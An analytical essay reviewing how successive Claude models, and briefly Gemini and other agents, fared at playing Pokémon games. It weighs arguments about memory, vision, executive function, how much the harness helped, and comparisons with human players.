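In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (March 2025), Julian Bradshaw argued that the missing skills were substantial. He blamed poor memory and, above all, weak executive function, the ability to set goals, rank them and keep them in mind. A friend he quoted, who had watched Claude play, noticed that it could train its Pokémon or move forward, but couldn't do both at the same time. When its team was too badly hurt to reach the next town, it didn't turn back to train instead.

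The friend mainly argued that Claude still failed in run 3 despite getting a better memory system after run 2. Good notes don't help much if the model wrongly decides it has reached its goal and deletes them. Bradshaw concluded that AI would probably need a new paradigm to reach general intelligence within two years.

A commenter replied that Bradshaw was bundling together memory, vision and executive function. The commenter guessed that Claude's executive function was not that bad and might match a person's. But its memory, especially for things it had seen, did seem to the commenter worse than a six-year-old's.

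The blackout loop shows why this is hard to settle. Claude woke at a Pokémon Center it had visited before and took it for one on the far side of the cave. A player who recognised the building would not have made this mistake, which points to visual memory. But a more careful player who didn't recognise it might have looked for proof before deleting the notes, which is closer to executive function. Either ability could have prevented the loop, so we can't tell from it which one was missing.

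### Children and the 26-hour figure

The same commenter objected to Bradshaw's claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. Children get stuck in Pokémon too. The carpet at the exit of the first room confused enough of them that the makers made it stick out in *FireRed*, a 2004 remake. One player recalled losing a whole team at Mt. Moon, assuming the game was over and deleting the save file. Claude's mistake about losing a whole team was different but not much stranger.

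Other commenters pointed out that games feel intuitive partly because their makers repeatedly test them on people, and nobody tested *Pokémon Red* on language models. A stuck child can also ask a friend or look up the answer, which Claude wasn't allowed to do.

Bradshaw also compared Claude with the average person, who he said finishes the game in 26 hours. The number comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them, so it leaves out everyone who gave up and probably overrepresents keen players. Bradshaw answered that keen players were a fair comparison because Claude was committed to finishing and had read a great deal about Pokémon. He also remembered taking about that long as a child. But the average still leaves out people who were determined to finish and failed.

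So the figure is too low for an average person, though nobody in the exchange could say by how much. Even if the true average were 100 hours, people would still finish the whole game in less time than the roughly 140 hours Bradshaw estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed for three badges. The claim about six-year-olds is much weaker, because nobody had measured one. A commenter suggested streaming a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been a better test.

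The more useful comparison may be how people get unstuck. One commenter played games as a child without understanding the English text and learned what the menus did by pressing buttons. After failing about five times in the same way, the commenter would suspect something was wrong and try something else. Walking and other routine actions also became automatic, so the one place where progress stopped was obvious. Claude has to think through every action, including the routine ones, so the obstacle stands out less.

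### How much the harness contributes

One commenter predicted that some model would finish *Pokémon Red* within three months. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with much more help from its harness, but Claude took another year. Gemini's second run took half as long as its first. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* attributed the improvement to the stream creator's tweaks, since the model was still Gemini 2.5 Pro.

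*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post from July 2026, develops the objection by examining nine published harnesses. Some were described as showing the model only the screen but also gave it coordinates from the game's memory. In one, the model never received the picture. Hershey's starter version supplies the player's money, badges, position and team, and the text of any dialogue. The post argues that a harness like this measures the engineer and the model together.

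Small additions can make a big difference, as the coloured squares did in *Research Notes* and the extra picture did in PokeGym. Jev is an extreme case: it picks its moves from a list of choices and isn't a language model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports its developer's claim that it beat the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Choosing from a prepared list let Jev avoid much of what made the game hard for Claude.

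The main worry about Hershey's own comparisons is that his harness kept changing between models. Commenters on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a May 2026 post, asked whether anyone had run the older models with the newest tools. Nobody had, because a run is too long and expensive.

But Hershey was also taking help away. By 2026 he had removed the critic, some hints about the visuals, much of the general advice and some limits on how Claude used its notes. He had done the same with his instructions in 2024, and the practice has since become company advice. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which thanks Hershey for helpful discussion, tells developers to keep testing their assumptions about what Claude can't do. In its main example, which is from another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as its context window filled up, so the engineers had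 the harness clear the window. The fix became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5, which no longer had the problem.

Anthropic also has evidence that the models themselves got better at deciding what to remember. It tested three models on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, and let them summarise their past work under the same set-up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Better searching may account for some of the difference, but Sonnet 4.5's score did not improve with a larger allowance for summarising.

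The notes from Pokémon changed in a similar way. After 14,000 actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town with 31 files, two of which said nearly the same thing about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of actions, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures, including that one wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID".

### Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reach the last cave

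Progress after 3.7 Sonnet was uneven. Opus 4.1 got stuck for good in the early middle of the game, like every Claude model before it, and Sonnet 4.5 then did worse, according to a comment on Bradshaw's post.

Opus 4.5 was the first to get past that stretch, though with difficulty. *On getting unstuck* recounts that it spent four days trying to cut through the roof of a gym. It could have got in by cutting down a small tree, which it found soon after it left to do something else and came back.

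Claude reached Silph Co., a multi-floor office tower, after about 29,000 actions. It needed a key lying on the ground, but it treated items on the ground as worthless. It checked the same floors for weeks and sometimes mistook the key for a person with nothing useful to say. The tower took just over 50,000 actions, more than the whole game up to that point.

The Safari Zone, which Hershey had expected to be a serious barrier for 3.7 Sonnet, took Opus 4.5 only about 8,000 steps. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* credits better notes and a fairly disciplined search. Claude still planned badly and left behind an item it would need for moving boulders, but when it discovered the mistake much later, it used its notes to get back there quickly.

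Memory didn't help in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches control the barriers. Claude couldn't work out which switch did what and kept writing down wrong answers. The mansion took another 112,000 actions. By about 230,000 actions, Claude had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles.

Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 actions and stayed there for months. To get through, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. According to the post, neither model could see the switches, which would make this simply a vision problem. One commenter disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different, but took it for an item or a floor decoration and moved on. It sometimes guessed correctly that the tile was a switch, and once recorded what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its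 files.

The commenter wrote from memory but gives more detail than the post, whose author admits to not having followed Opus 4.6 closely. If the commenter is right, both sides of the executive-function dispute were partly right. Claude's visual memory was poor, since a child this far into the game would know what an item looks like. But Claude also ignored the one tile that looked different while it was looking for a place to put a boulder, which is hard to blame on poor eyesight alone.

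### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. Hershey had given it two new tools, one for zooming in on part of the screen and one for saving screenshots to look at later. He also let it send longer sequences of button presses in one action.

The zoom tool was probably meant for the switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. Saved screenshots helped a little, for instance when Claude mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop and later corrected itself. A commenter thought the longer sequences mattered more, because Claude could run from wild Pokémon in fewer actions and had more of its context window left for the puzzles. The longer sequences also make its action count hard to compare with earlier models' counts.

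Luck may have played a part. Claude never taught a Pokémon to dig, and had thrown away the item needed to do so. Earlier models had dug their way out of caves when they got confused, which undid their progress. Another commenter doubted that digging out would have ruined the run, since Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and could solve them again quickly.

The win is good evidence for Hershey's view that a small gain can turn failure into success. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes Opus 4.7 as only somewhat smarter than 4.6, but Opus 4.7's better vision happened to solve the last of many obstacles. 3.7 Sonnet, however, was missing more than a "tiny set of skills". *On getting unstuck* finds no clear turning point over the year, only steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to avoid tunnel vision.

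Hershey's emphasis on changing course also needs a qualification, because a model has to judge when a plan is worth continuing, and Opus 4.7 still did this badly. It was quicker to try something else when it got stuck, which helped within a puzzle, but it also abandoned whole caves that it could have solved. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get a move that lights the way, although the harness already marked where it could walk.

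Claude did plan ahead in the final battles. After narrowly losing to the champion, it bought healing items and tried again. As far as anyone can tell from the stream, it was still the same general kind of agent when it won, a language model that relied on notes and summaries. Its win makes its failures at Pokémon weaker evidence that a new paradigm is necessary, but doesn't refute Bradshaw, who thought general intelligence within two years would require one.

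### FireRed from pictures alone

In June 2026, Anthropic removed most of the remaining help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 beat *FireRed* using only screenshots, although earlier Claude models had struggled even with more tools. The remake isn't quite the same test as *Pokémon Red*, since it fixed at least the carpet problem, but the result answers much of the harness objection because Fable 5 had to find its own way around.

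Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of attempts or the cost. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* therefore built a similar harness and ran Fable 5 on a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*. The game kept running while the model thought. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 actions, at a cost of $65.40. The experiment stopped at 2,000 actions, out of an estimated tens of thousands for a full game, so it confirms only the early part of Anthropic's result.

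Hershey became more cautious about the result after reading the model's reasoning. Just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 correctly predicted that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also mentioned Professor Oak's parcel 141 actions before receiving it. Its instructions had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. A model that remembers the plot has less to work out and is less likely to miss an errand, as happened in run 2, which ended because the visit to Bill was missed. Opus 4.7 had this advantage as well, although neither model seems to have memorised solutions to individual puzzles.

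The author also instructed Fable 5 to treat its notes as guesses. The author added this instruction after a small model wrote a note that every direction of movement failed, then relied on it for more than 1,800 actions. Hershey would probably want to know whether Fable 5 still needed the warning, but the author didn't test it without one.

Hershey's forecast that a win would make the test uninteresting looks partly right. Anthropic moved on to a harder version, and also reported results from *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which access to saved notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. Early in 2026, a few months before Claude beat Pokémon, Hershey still called the game "a pretty hard problem for a computer program" in remarks to the Wall Street Journal that 3DTested's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competing* repeated.
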